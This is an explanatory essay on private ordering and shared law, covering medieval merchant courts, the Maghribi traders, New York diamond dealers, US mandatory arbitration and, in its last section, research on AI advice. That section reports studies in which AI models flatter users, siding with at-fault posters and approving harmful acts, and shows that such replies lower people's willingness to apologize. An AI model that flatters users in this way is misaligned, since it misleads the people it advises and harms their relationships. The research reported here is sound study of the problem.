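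Cheating brings an extra $150, so the judge has to award at least $100 to cancel the gain. That is also enough to make complaining worthwhile. But the award can't be so large that the cheat would rather leave the trade. Each future deal is worth $80 to him after the fee, and all of them together are worth $720 today, so he will pay an award of up to $480. Any award between $100 and $480 keeps the traders honest. With g for the profit on an honest deal, q for the judge's fee, t for the extra profit from cheating and F for what the damages cost the cheat, the condition is

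t ≤ F ≤ (g − q) × δ/(1 − δ),

and the damages must also cover the cost of complaining. If a trader comes to market so seldom that his discount factor is 0.6, his future deals are worth only $120. No award is then both large enough to deter him and small enough for him to pay.

Checking a stranger's record mostly protects other people, so a trader might see little reason to pay $20 for it. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by letting the judge hear complaints only from traders who checked. A trader who skips the fee can't bring a complaint if he is cheated, and his partner knows this.

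The judge could also be corrupt, for example by threatening to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist. In the model, traders can resist this if they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time. They then refuse to pay and stay away, so the judge loses their fees. Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real cheat's record, and they don't solve that problem.

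The model shows that a list of unpaid judgments can be enough to support trade, but it assumes a judge who always finds the truth, traders who agree on what cheating is, and a single trading centre. Milgrom and colleagues say they can't explain how news of a cheat reached other towns. The Champagne fairs, large markets in north-eastern France in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, inspired the model, and by their own account the people who ran those fairs controlled entry and locked up cheats. They think states later took over because officials who could seize a debtor's goods spared merchants the cost of checking each other.

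### What happened at the fairs

The English village of St. Ives held one of the country's largest fairs, and the fair's court left unusually full records from 1270 to 1324. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs 2002) uses these records to test whether merchants ran their own law. The fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey under a grant from the king. The abbot's steward presided over the court, and his officers seized goods and collected fines. Merchants decided many of the cases, but this is weak evidence of self-government, because unfree villagers decided each other's cases in much the same way in the ordinary manor courts nearby.

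Sachs examined 332 published cases and found that the court decided eleven of them, at least in part, "according to the law merchant". The editors chose cases to show as much commercial law as possible, so the share in the complete records is probably smaller. Even those eleven were inconsistent. A merchant from Cologne needed five people to swear in support of his claim to some wine, but two were enough in two other cases. Private arbitration clearly appears in only one case, and the abbot still collected his fines.

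In 1315 a cloth merchant named Simon Dederic complained to a royal court that an abbot's bailiff had handed his seized cloth to a creditor too soon. Dederic said that under the law merchant, every fair in the kingdom kept such goods until the following year. The bailiff said that under the law merchant, the goods went to the creditor when the fair closed. The court summoned 48 merchants from four cities to say which man was right, but their answer has not survived. Other English fairs had different rules on this point, so both men may have been honestly describing what they knew. The case shows that royal judges respected merchants' customs, and that merchants had no final authority of their own to settle what those customs were.

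Sachs also infers that the merchants did not ostracize cheats in any organized way, because some defendants appear repeatedly in the records. This is weak evidence against the private-judge model, because in that model a cheat who pays the damages goes back to trading with a clean record.

Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, makes a broader case against the story. In the early thirteenth century, merchants at the Champagne fairs took contract disputes to the town and church courts that had witnessed their contracts. They came to prefer the fair wardens' court only from 1274, just after the king of France took over jurisdiction. The wardens began regularly banning defaulters from the fairs in the 1260s and 1270s, when the fairs were already declining as places to buy and sell goods. These bans, the best-known sanction in the story, therefore can't explain the fairs' success. Edwards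 and Ogilvie similarly conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and fell with public authorities' policies.

Local law also took priority in the towns. Foreign communities in Bruges could negotiate the right to settle their internal disputes under their own law, but the town's aldermen expected to judge disputes between different communities under Bruges law. The Ottoman arrangement was similar, with a kadi instead of a town council. Merchants often preferred arbitration to a lawsuit, but according to Kadens, the arbitrators apparently applied local law or the law of the parties' home town, and the parties then registered the award with a public court so that the court could enforce it.

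Foreigners could trade under many different rules because other people made a living by explaining them. An innkeeper in Bruges told guests about local customs and other traders' reputations, and could be liable for goods they bought on credit. Brokers found buyers, helped negotiate deals and gave some assurance that they would go through properly. Merchants also stayed for weeks or months, long enough to learn the rules themselves. This is compatible diversity, in which a Florentine could predict how a court in Bruges would judge him even though its law was not his own.

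Expulsion could also be less damaging than the story suggests. In the mid-fourteenth century, the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns, expelled a German merchant named Tideman Bloumeroot and forbade its members to form partnerships with him. He became a citizen of Bruges, set up as a moneychanger and died ten years later as one of the richest men in town. One case can't show how most expelled merchants fared, but it illustrates the gap Milgrom and colleagues admitted, that a boycott is a weak threat to someone who can start again elsewhere.

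### Why the law looked universal

*The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria* (Cordes, 2003) uses an English shipping case to show how later jurists came to treat a supposed universal law as historical fact. In 1756 French pirates seized an English ship, the *Sarah*, 17 days into a 21-day voyage, and another English ship recaptured her. The judge, Lord Mansfield, had to decide how much the cargo's owner still owed for its transport. He halved the disputed £150, because half the cargo's value had gone to the rescuers as their reward, and awarded 17/21 of the remaining £75, or about £61, for the part of the voyage completed. He held that maritime laws from ancient Rhodes onwards had all followed this principle of proportion.

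Medieval rules on shipwreck varied. Suppose a merchant agreed to pay £100 for transport, the ship broke up four-fifths of the way there, and the crew saved the whole cargo. He owed £50 under one rule in the law of the German port of Lübeck, £100 under another, and £80 under the Hanseatic League's statutes.

Cordes thinks merchants shared interests more than rules. They wanted quick trials, better ways of proving a claim and reliable contracts. By the eleventh century, notaries in Genoa and Pisa were drawing up one kind of partnership contract in a standard form, which traders probably copied because it worked. Nothing suggests that anyone had to use it. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, likewise argues that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, and that custom usually changed when it moved between places.

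The phrase "law merchant" was originally English and mostly referred to special court procedures, such as easier ways of proving a debt. Its wider meaning came largely from a seventeenth-century dispute over courts. English merchants were losing access to the Admiralty court, which they liked, and the merchant Gerard Malynes argued in 1622 that their law was universal and so belonged in any court. Sachs and others credit the German scholar Levin Goldschmidt with reviving the idea in the nineteenth century. Dyble disagrees because Goldschmidt qualified his claims of universality and gave a large role to Roman law and town statutes. Dyble gives more weight to a prize essay that William Mitchell wrote as a Cambridge student in 1903, and to Clive Schmitthoff, who used the medieval example in the early 1960s to encourage commercial lawyers from both sides of the Cold War to cooperate.

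### What defenders of private ordering reply

Some defenders, including Harold Berman, whose *Law and Revolution* (1983) made the story popular, allowed for differences of detail. Berman was more interested in the new legal ideas that merchants created, and merchants did help to develop insurance, bills of exchange and the law of agency. But Dyble objects that this development took centuries and was never complete, so it can't show that a single body of law existed at any particular time.

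Benson (2010) argues that a law merchant evolves wherever commerce emerges, and cites colonial America, Eastern Europe, cyberspace and underground markets. The historians' evidence does little to weaken this claim, which doesn't require one code for all of Europe, but it does make the medieval example less important, since each later case needs its own evidence. In *One More Time With Feeling*, Leeson argues that the evidence contradicts the objections that international trade was too small to matter until recently, that state courts always backed private arbitration, and that the law merchant is a myth. The objection about state courts is the hardest to dismiss for the Middle Ages, because merchants took their awards to public courts.

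Masten and Prufer (2014) see a narrower role for private enforcement. They argue that communities and courts suit different transactions, and that courts can weaken community enforcement. This is plausible, since someone shunned by their community can still do business with strangers who trust the courts.

Defenders also tend to assume that competition between courts produces better law. Hadfield and Weingast conjectured that courts with clear and consistent rulings would win in places like medieval Europe. The economic model in *Legal Competition in the Medieval World* (2013) gives the opposite result. Its courts have overlapping jurisdictions, and its litigants prefer different doctrines. Unless someone reforms the system, the courts adopt different doctrines so that they can charge more to the litigants who favour each one. Contracts become harder to sustain, and people trade less. The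 model shows how competing tribunals could diverge even when nobody's values have changed, though it is not a finding about actual courts.

### The Maghribi traders

The economist Avner Greif studied a different medieval example, the Maghribi traders, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). They were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in old Cairo. A merchant in Cairo who sent flax to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it, and couldn't see what price the agent got. Greif argued that the Maghribis hired each other as agents, passed on news of cheating by letter, and all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them until he made amends. Around 1055 they accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped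 doing business with him until he paid compensation.

A shared boycott would also have let merchants pay agents less to keep them honest. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth $1,000 and valued each trip's wage at 0.9 of the one before. If he could find a new employer after missing two trips, a merchant would have to pay him about $369 a trip to keep him honest. If nobody would ever hire him again, $100 a trip would be enough.

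Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined Greif's evidence in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012) and found no proof of a closed coalition that punished cheats together. They argue that the traders had looser networks of trusted associates and also used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did. Greif replied the same year that many of the legal cases they cited concerned other kinds of business, and that courts played only a marginal role in controlling agents abroad. Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about how widely news of cheating spread and whether the whole group acted on it. The few hundred surviving letters may never be enough to settle the question.

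### Diamonds in New York

The diamond trade offers better evidence because researchers could interview the traders. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members traded valuable stones on oral agreements. Dealers closed a sale with a handshake and the Yiddish words *mazel und broche*, "luck and blessing". The club treated this as binding, although American law usually requires something in writing for a sale of that size.

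Members agreed in advance to take their trade disputes to the club's arbitrators, who were dealers elected by other members. A member who went to court instead risked a fine or suspension. The arbitrators relied on trade custom and common sense, and generally gave no written reasons. They kept an award secret if the loser paid. If he didn't, the club displayed his picture and informed diamond exchanges in other countries. This is very close to the record that Milgrom and colleagues' judge keeps, except that the club also notified exchanges abroad.

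State courts enforced the club's awards, as they do a beth din's, but could also set them aside. In *Goldfinger v. Lisker* (1986), New York's highest court set one aside because an arbitrator had spoken privately with one of the parties.

Bernstein's account left open what stops a dealer from disappearing with a fortune in diamonds, which fits in a pocket and sells anywhere. A dealer who plans to disappear needn't fear a court or a club. In *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006), the legal scholar Barak Richman found that the trade relied on people who would lose more than future business by cheating. Established dealers mostly came from families in the business and wanted to pass on a good name to their children, so even those close to retirement had a reason to be honest. Many brokers and cutters were ultra-Orthodox Jews who owned little, but if they stole, they could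 lose their place in the religious community their lives revolved around. The club's arbitration worked because families and congregations supported it.

By the time Richman wrote *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), this trust was breaking down. Competition had become global, much of the work had moved to India, and New York dealers were earning less. A place in the trade was worth less, so the threat of losing it deterred dealers less. In the private-judge model, too, the rules and arbitrators could lose their authority without changing. If the profit on an honest deal in the earlier example falls from $100 to $35, future deals are worth only $135, and cheating for an extra $150 pays again.

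### What made private ordering work, and for whom

Private enforcement worked best where people expected to keep dealing with each other, news of cheating spread reliably, and cheaters stood to lose more from expulsion than they gained by cheating. The New York dealers met all three conditions for a long time. They could also turn to the courts if private enforcement failed, as could merchants in medieval towns. How much the courts contributed is uncertain, because an effective threat of legal action would result in few lawsuits.

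The four conditions for coexistence held unevenly. Diamond dealers agreed on who decided disputes because they had signed up to the club's arbitration. At St. Ives, the abbot and the king's bailiffs were still fighting over the fair in 1252, and the king ended the dispute three years later by selling his rights to the abbot. Both places had outside review, since royal judges heard complaints against the fair court and New York judges could reject the club's awards. Medieval merchants could also leave. German merchants moved out of Bruges several times to press for better terms, and the town had to take their complaints seriously. A diamond dealer could quit the club, but a broker who left after a scandal might also lose friends and his children's marriage prospects. The club could apply its own sanctions as long as membership was valuable, while the fairs depended on a lord's officers for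 enforcement.

Outsiders did better at the fair than in the private networks. A butcher from St. Ives could invoke the law merchant against another trader, and in 1312 two servants argued there that even an earl or a bishop counted as a merchant if he traded. The court was open to all of them because it belonged to the abbot and earned him money. The diamond trade gave credit to people whose families or congregations could vouch for them, and a stranger had neither. Daniel and Yusuf would be strangers to each other in this sense, since neither could threaten the other with expulsion from a group. Someone who buys an engagement ring from a New York dealer is also a stranger in this sense, so if the stone turns out to be glass, the buyer needs ordinary sales law and somebody outside the trade to enforce it.

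## What has mandatory arbitration done to shared legal rules?

New York's diamond dealers accepted their arbitrators by joining a club, but most Americans who have agreed to arbitrate did so by taking a job or opening an account, and many don't remember it. Suppose Yusuf takes a warehouse job and, on his first day, agrees to take any legal dispute with the company to private arbitration, without joining his claim to other workers' claims. The company then doesn't pay him for the ten minutes he spends each morning logging in and loading the day's orders. At $18 an hour, he loses $720 over a year of 240 working days.

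If the worker sues, the company can ask the judge to send the case to an arbitrator, and the judge will usually have to agree. The arbitrator should apply the same wage law a court would have applied. Lawyers call this mandatory or forced arbitration because the company writes the arbitration clause before any dispute exists, and the worker or customer must accept it to get the job or the product.

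Sheri Shelton, who delivered orders for Walmart, sued for herself and 14,506 other drivers in California. She argued that they were employees and that Walmart owed them $17.8 million in overtime and other payments, or about $1,229 each. As Horton (2025) recounts in *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*, Walmart produced a contract of nearly 8,000 words that Shelton had accepted before starting work. It required her to arbitrate alone. Six months after she sued, the case left court, presumably to continue as one driver's claim.

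### How a 1925 statute came to cover warehouse jobs

Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 because judges had long refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate future disputes. Section 2 makes those agreements enforceable except on grounds that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud or duress. According to Horton, most experts think Congress meant the Act to be a procedural rule for federal courts, covering factual disputes between merchants. Lawmakers also intended to exclude all employment contracts.

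The Act makes an award hard to overturn. A court can set one aside on the same few grounds as a religious award, such as fraud or a biased arbitrator. A mistake about the law is not one of them, so if Yusuf's arbitrator misreads the wage statute, Yusuf has almost no chance of getting a court to correct it. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties cannot contract for closer federal court review under the Act. Barr's *Mandatory Arbitration in Consumer Finance and Investor Contracts* quotes the Court's description of arbitration as a bargain in which people give up appeals and strict procedure in return for lower costs and greater efficiency.

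Starting in the 1980s, the Court read the Act much more broadly. In 1984 it held that the Act overrides state law, and in 1991 it held that an employee who had agreed to arbitrate could not take an age discrimination claim to court. In 2010 it approved "delegation clauses", which leave the arbitrator to decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid.

*AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) was a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce contract terms that banned class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, where a company had allegedly cheated many customers of small sums. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had written in an earlier case that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". AT&T tried to meet this objection by promising an extra $10,000, and double lawyers' fees,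 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company had offered to settle. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act displaced California's rule. According to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the Court also regarded AT&T's clause as fundamentally fair.

Workers also argued that federal labour law, which protects employees' right to act together, protects their right to go to court together. The National Labor Relations Board agreed in 2012, but the Supreme Court rejected that view in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). If Yusuf has 5,000 colleagues with the same complaint, each has a claim for only $720, but together they could bring a $3.6 million case that would interest any employment lawyer.

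### How many people the clauses cover

A 1992 survey found that about 2 percent of nonunion companies had arbitration in their procedures. Alexander Colvin's 2017 survey for the Economic Policy Institute, *The growing use of mandatory arbitration*, covered 627 private employers. Just under 54 percent required their nonunion workers to arbitrate, and these employers had 56.2 percent of the workers. Applied to all nonunion private-sector workers, that share came to 60.1 million people. About 41 percent of those workers had also given up class actions.

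The total may be somewhat high, because Colvin surveyed only workplaces with at least 50 employees and applied the result to smaller ones too, although he found that big companies use the clauses more. But the total may have grown since, because he did the survey before *Epic Systems* removed the last legal doubt about class action bans at work. A later report by the same institute and the Center for Popular Democracy, summarized in Portside's *Unchecked Corporate Power*, forecast that the clauses would cover more than 80 percent of private nonunion workers by 2024.

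Horton's newer figures cover companies instead of people. He collected 582 arbitration clauses, mostly from court files, that were used by the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Nearly 80 percent of the companies required at least some of their customers or workers to arbitrate. Of the clauses, 77 percent expressly banned class actions and 78 percent contained a delegation clause. In telecommunications, transport, media, and food and drug stores, every Fortune 500 company that sold to consumers used arbitration clauses somewhere. But some used them only for certain customers, so Horton doubts the figures prove that people have no alternative.

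### What happens to the claims

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a new federal agency, to study arbitration clauses in financial contracts. The bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) drew on 850 agreements, 1,800 arbitration disputes and 3,400 federal lawsuits, according to FinTech Futures' *CFPB Releases Arbitration Study; Considers Next Steps for Regulation* (2015).

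Over two years, consumers obtained relief in 78 of 1,060 cases filed with the American Arbitration Association, the largest provider of arbitrators. They won less than $400,000 altogether, and arbitrators ordered consumers in about 263 other cases to pay companies $2.8 million, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *The CFPB's Final Report on Predispute Arbitration* (2015). Class action settlements over five years totaled $2.7 billion, including fees. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that at least 34 million people received at least $1.1 billion of that in cash.

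Industry groups replied that customers who win in arbitration get about 166 times as much as the average member of a class action, a figure that JD Supra's *The Beginning of the End of Arbitration* repeats. That is roughly right, since the winners in the bureau's sample got about $5,000 each, while 34 million class members shared $1.1 billion, or about $32 each. But there were only 78 winning cases, and the companies paid far more through class actions. Individual lawsuits didn't bring in much either. Consumers filed about 1,200 a year in federal court, and the cases the bureau analysed yielded just under $1 million, according to a summary on JD Supra. Being able to sue as a group mattered more than whether a judge or an arbitrator decided the case.

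*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study*, a critique of the report, raises a better objection. Most arbitrations end in a settlement, and the bureau had no data on what those settlements paid, so its $400,000 figure leaves out much of what consumers received. The missing settlements would have to total an enormous sum to close the gap with class actions. The evidence also counts against companies' claim that arbitration lets them charge less. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, quotes the bureau's finding that prices did not rise significantly at companies that dropped their arbitration clauses.

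In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule against using arbitration clauses to block class actions, and Congress repealed it within months. Republicans also repealed many of the Obama administration's other limits on the clauses, according to *Arbitration Nation* (2019).

In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, Estlund (2018) tried to count the employment claims that nobody brings. She estimated how many claims workers not bound by arbitration clauses took to court in 2016, and how many the workers bound by them would have brought at the same rate.

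| Claims in court, 2016 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Federal lawsuits, leaving out government workers | 26,300 |
| State lawsuits | 195,000 |
| Workers included in federal group suits over pay | 350,000 |
| Total | 571,300 |

If all those claims came from the 44 percent of workers without an arbitration clause, the other 56 percent should have produced 56/44 as many, or about 727,000. If workers with clauses filed their share of those claims in court too, 56 percent of the claims, or about 320,000, should have gone on to arbitration. The AAA handles about half of employment arbitrations, so Estlund doubled its average yearly caseload to estimate that there were 5,126 a year in all. Under either assumption, fewer than 2 percent of the expected claims reached an arbitrator.

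The largest number in Estlund's estimate is also the weakest. She assumed that 7,000 group suits over pay covered 50 workers each, which she considered cautious. Without those 350,000 workers, the expected number of arbitrations would fall to between about 124,000 and 282,000, and at most 4 percent of them would have been filed. She also acknowledges that companies with arbitration clauses may break the law less often or settle more complaints through internal mediation. Neither seems likely to explain such a large gap between expected and actual arbitrations.

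She attributes much of this to lawyers' decisions about which cases to take. Employment lawyers accept only about a tenth of the people who approach them, even when the case can go to court. In studies she cites, employees won something in 19.1 percent of AAA cases and 29.7 percent of federal discrimination cases. A separate study put the median award at $36,500 in AAA arbitration and $176,426 in federal discrimination cases. The two sets of cases differ and researchers dispute the comparison, but a lawyer who earns a share of the winnings would prefer court.

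### Why a private judge has little reason to explain

Even the claims that reach an arbitrator may leave nothing for other people to learn from. "Adjudication as a Private Good" (1979), by William Landes and Richard Posner, explains why. Two parties pay an arbitrator to decide their dispute. A well-reasoned decision also helps strangers with the same problem, but they don't pay for it, and competing arbitrators can copy it, so the arbitrator has little financial incentive to write one.

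Suppose an arbitrator charges $5,000 to decide whether Yusuf's log-in time counts as work, and would charge another $3,000 to write an opinion that states a general rule. Another 200 warehouses have the same dispute, and the opinion would save each of them $500 in legal advice. That makes it worth $100,000 to those warehouses but perhaps only a few hundred dollars to the two parties, so the parties don't order it. Public courts avoid this problem because taxpayers pay the judge and anyone can read the opinion.

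In "The Day Doctrine Died" (2016), the legal scholar Myriam Gilles asked what would happen if every case in some field went to arbitrators who published nothing. They would keep applying the rules that judges had made, but no new case could change those rules. According to Allan Erbsen's review in the online law journal Jotwell, she tested the idea on recent antitrust, consumer protection and employment discrimination decisions, and found many that had changed the law in disputes between people who already had a contract. Those decisions would not exist if the contracts had contained an enforceable arbitration clause. Gilles concluded that the law in these areas would stop developing.

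Erbsen expects mandatory arbitration to slow the development of shared legal rules rather than stop it, because government agencies can still sue and some contracts have no arbitration clause. He also points out that the effect varies by field. Courts will keep hearing injury cases because a pedestrian hit by a delivery van, for example, has no contract with the delivery company. A wage claim always involves a contract, which can require arbitration. Nobody knows how many cases judges need to keep a field of law up to date.

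Drahozal's *Arbitration and Rule Production* (2021) gives the fullest reply, arguing that Landes and Posner considered only the arbitrator's incentives and left out those of the parties and the arbitration organizations. A company that expected the log-in argument in 200 of its own warehouses might pay $3,000 for a clear rule. But it would want a rule in its own favour, and Yusuf has less reason to pay for one because he expects to have this argument only once. Drahozal also says that arbitrators in consumer and employment cases often give reasons, that some of these awards become public, and that arbitrators in several fields follow earlier awards. Estlund, writing three years earlier, described employment awards as terse and rarely published. Both may be right about different awards.

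Drahozal also argues that arbitration hardly changes the stock of precedent if it removes cases that would have settled anyway. Marc Galanter argued in the 1970s that companies with many similar disputes settle the ones they might lose, partly to avoid a bad precedent, and these may be the cases they now send to arbitration. This is plausible for large individual claims but less so for small ones like Yusuf's. A company has to settle a $3.6 million class action or fight it in front of a judge, but it can wait for one man with a $720 claim to give up.

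Companies have also been slower to adopt the clauses than critics predicted. Rutledge and Drahozal (2014), in *Sticky Arbitration Clauses*, found that most franchisors had not switched to arbitration after *Concepcion*. *Arbitration and Rule Production* reports that many standard contracts still had no arbitration clause ten years after the decision. Workers filed about 31,000 employment cases in federal court in 2016, so judges could still make employment law. Arbitration has also expanded the law on arbitration itself. Horton describes a steady flow of precedent under the Act, as judges rule on one clause after another.

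### How the clauses turned against the companies

To make individual arbitration look fair, many companies agreed to pay most of the arbitrators' fees, and the main arbitration providers limited what a consumer or worker could owe. Around 2020, lawyers began to use these fee rules in what they call mass arbitration, signing up thousands of people with the same complaint and filing each claim separately, as the clauses required. The company then owed a fee on each claim before any hearing. About 75,000 claims left Amazon facing tens of millions of dollars in fees, and in 2021 it dropped the clause for its customers. TikTok did the same in 2023, partly because it feared mass claims. Glover (2023), in *Recent Developments in Mandatory Arbitration Warfare*, thinks this put companies on the defensive for perhaps the first time in decades.

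Other companies rewrote their clauses, and some now require a few test cases first, to anchor settlement talks, or limit how many claims can go ahead at once (Rogers, 2024). If a clause let 2,000 claims proceed 20 at a time and each batch took four months, the last claimants would wait about 33 years.

Mass arbitration gets money to people who would otherwise have received nothing, but it does little for public law. It puts pressure on companies through arbitration fees, and when a company settles to avoid those fees, no one rules on the complaint. Amazon's decision to stop requiring arbitration may do more, because its customers can now sue in court, where a judge may publish a ruling.

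In the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2022, Congress let people who allege either one ignore an arbitration clause, or a ban on group claims, that they accepted before the dispute. A court decides whether the Act applies, even if the contract leaves that decision to an arbitrator. A woman who prefers a private hearing can still choose arbitration, but her employer can no longer force her into it. This resembles Boyd's proposal in Ontario that a woman's consent should count only once a dispute had begun, though Boyd was worried about families and congregations, while Congress was worried about employers.

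The 2022 Act passed with support from both parties, which Horton thinks has encouraged critics of arbitration to seek further limits. A bill proposed in 2023 would have extended the same rule to consumer, employment, antitrust and civil rights claims. The 2022 Act took effect without a struggle over who had authority, because arbitration clauses got all their force from the 1925 statute.

### Rival norms, or public rules that fewer people test

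This looks little like the rivalry between a beth din and a civil court. Yusuf's employer has no separate definition of a wage, and its arbitrators apply the same statutes as judges. If they and the judges disagree about log-in time, they disagree about what one law means. The clauses do split up procedure. Shelton's contract had its own rules on evidence and costs, and Horton compares such contracts to private versions of the federal courts' rulebook. A worker who changes jobs may come under different procedures without knowing it, but people don't form their sense of right and wrong from the filing rules in an employment contract.

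Mandatory arbitration makes it harder for people to find out what the shared rules mean. In the parts trade, Marta and Yusuf could act together against the wholesaler because Ines heard complaints openly and published her rulings. If she heard complaints in private, or if the mechanics stopped bringing them, her standard would stay the same on paper, but people could no longer use it to know when to act. Estlund makes a related point about reputation. A lawsuit puts the worker's allegations on a public docket, where customers and other workers can see them, and arbitration usually doesn't. Glover (2015), in *Disappearing Claims and the Erosion of Substantive Law*, goes further and argues that the Court's arbitration rulings undermine the legal rights themselves, beyond any damage to public confidence in courts.

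In a recent Yale Law Journal note, Berrizbeitia focuses on coordination, arguing that arbitration law stops workers, consumers and small merchants from acting together against large companies. This resembles Hadfield and Weingast's problem, in which a seller keeps cheating if one buyer complains but stops if two do. A class action ban leaves Yusuf in the position of the lone buyer. This problem differs from the fragmentation that people fear from AI, because Yusuf and his colleagues may agree completely about what the company did wrong.

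A lack of court rulings could still lead to division later. If judges stop ruling on log-in time, warehouse workers and managers might each settle on their own view of it, with no new decision to reconcile them. This is a guess, because the evidence on the clauses counts contracts, claims and awards and doesn't measure what people think the law is.

The conditions for stable coexistence were poorly met, because an agreement about who decides what is weak when one side doesn't know about it. Judges know when to send a case to arbitration, but workers often don't know they have signed anything, which is why Colvin surveyed employers. Gilles adds in *Arbitration In Name Only* that some clauses let the company change the terms whenever it likes, without notice.

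The minimum rules survive in the statutes, but outside review of arbitration is weak. A court can't correct an arbitrator's reading of the law, and a delegation clause takes away much of its power to examine the agreement. The large arbitration providers partly make up for this by refusing cases under clauses that break their fairness standards, but an estimated 30 percent of employment clauses use other providers or none. Hadfield and Weingast wanted the person who applies a standard to have no stake in the result, but Estlund cites a New York Times investigation in which more than three dozen arbitrators said they felt beholden to the companies that brought them work.

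Exit means refusing the job or the phone contract, which is easy only where a competitor has no arbitration clause. These tribunals also have no community to enforce their awards. Nobody will shun Yusuf for ignoring an award, and an employer that refuses to pay one has only a state court to fear. The state is therefore free to return any kind of dispute to its courts, as it did in 2022, but it has left most other kinds in arbitration.

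## What does AI advice do to people's moral judgments?

An AI advisor can change a person's idea of a fair day's pay, whereas the arbitration clause in Yusuf's warehouse contract changed only where he could take a complaint. Researchers have tested how AI advice affects moral judgments by comparing people's judgments before and after the advice, or by giving different people different advice.

Many people already ask AI for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys which found that nearly a third of American teenagers talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice. The Pew Research Center found that only 12 percent of teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management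 Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. The answers depend on the wording of the questions, none of which was specifically about right and wrong.

### Three effects that look alike

Suppose Daniel and Yusuf each rate, from 1 to 9, how wrong it was to keep the $800 deposit. Daniel says 3 and Yusuf says 7. If their advisors confirm what each man already thinks, Daniel might drop to 2 and Yusuf rise to 8. If the advisors push all their users the same way, they might end at 4 and 8, as far apart as before. If the advisors move communities apart, Daniel's congregation comes to excuse landlords and Yusuf's mosque comes to blame them.

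Normative fragmentation requires communities to move apart. Confirmation is easy to mistake for this, because Daniel and Yusuf disagree more after it.

### Advisors that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and counted how many approved.

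In response to 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers approved 39 percent of the time, and AI models approved far more often. Another 2,000 messages came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. Voters had found all of these writers at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The models also approved of 47 percent of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

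The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than people do. That is almost exactly the average of the figures for the three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47), so "49 percent" probably means 49 percentage points. If so, the models affirmed about 87 percent of users who made ordinary requests.

The Reddit result is less striking than it looks because every writer had lost the vote. A model could disagree with the voters only by siding with the user, and one that answered at random would have done so half the time. Testing the models on quarrels in which the writer won the vote would show whether they flatter people or just judge these cases badly. The gap on ordinary requests doesn't have this problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

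Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit quarrel and read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved. The table shows how much the supportive replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

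| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying its stated author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real. In the live chat, willingness to apologize or make amends fell by about 10 percent. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75 percent of those the AI had criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had defended.

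Nobody in these experiments got a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. The differences could therefore come from flattery making some people surer of themselves, criticism making others less sure, or both. The experiments also measured everything straight after the reply, so they can't show whether anyone still refused to apologize the next day.

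Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were about 13 percent more inclined to use the same source again. A company that wants people to return therefore has a reason to keep its model agreeable. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it, but replies they knew came from an AI affected their judgments just as much.

This kind of flattery divides people by their role in a dispute. Daniel's advisor makes him surer that a landlord may keep a deposit over an oil stain, but a Muslim landlord would get the same support as Daniel, and a Jewish tenant the same support as Yusuf. Both congregations include landlords and tenants, so the congregations need not move apart. Still, if fewer people apologize, more disputes will probably need a tribunal. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of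 view.

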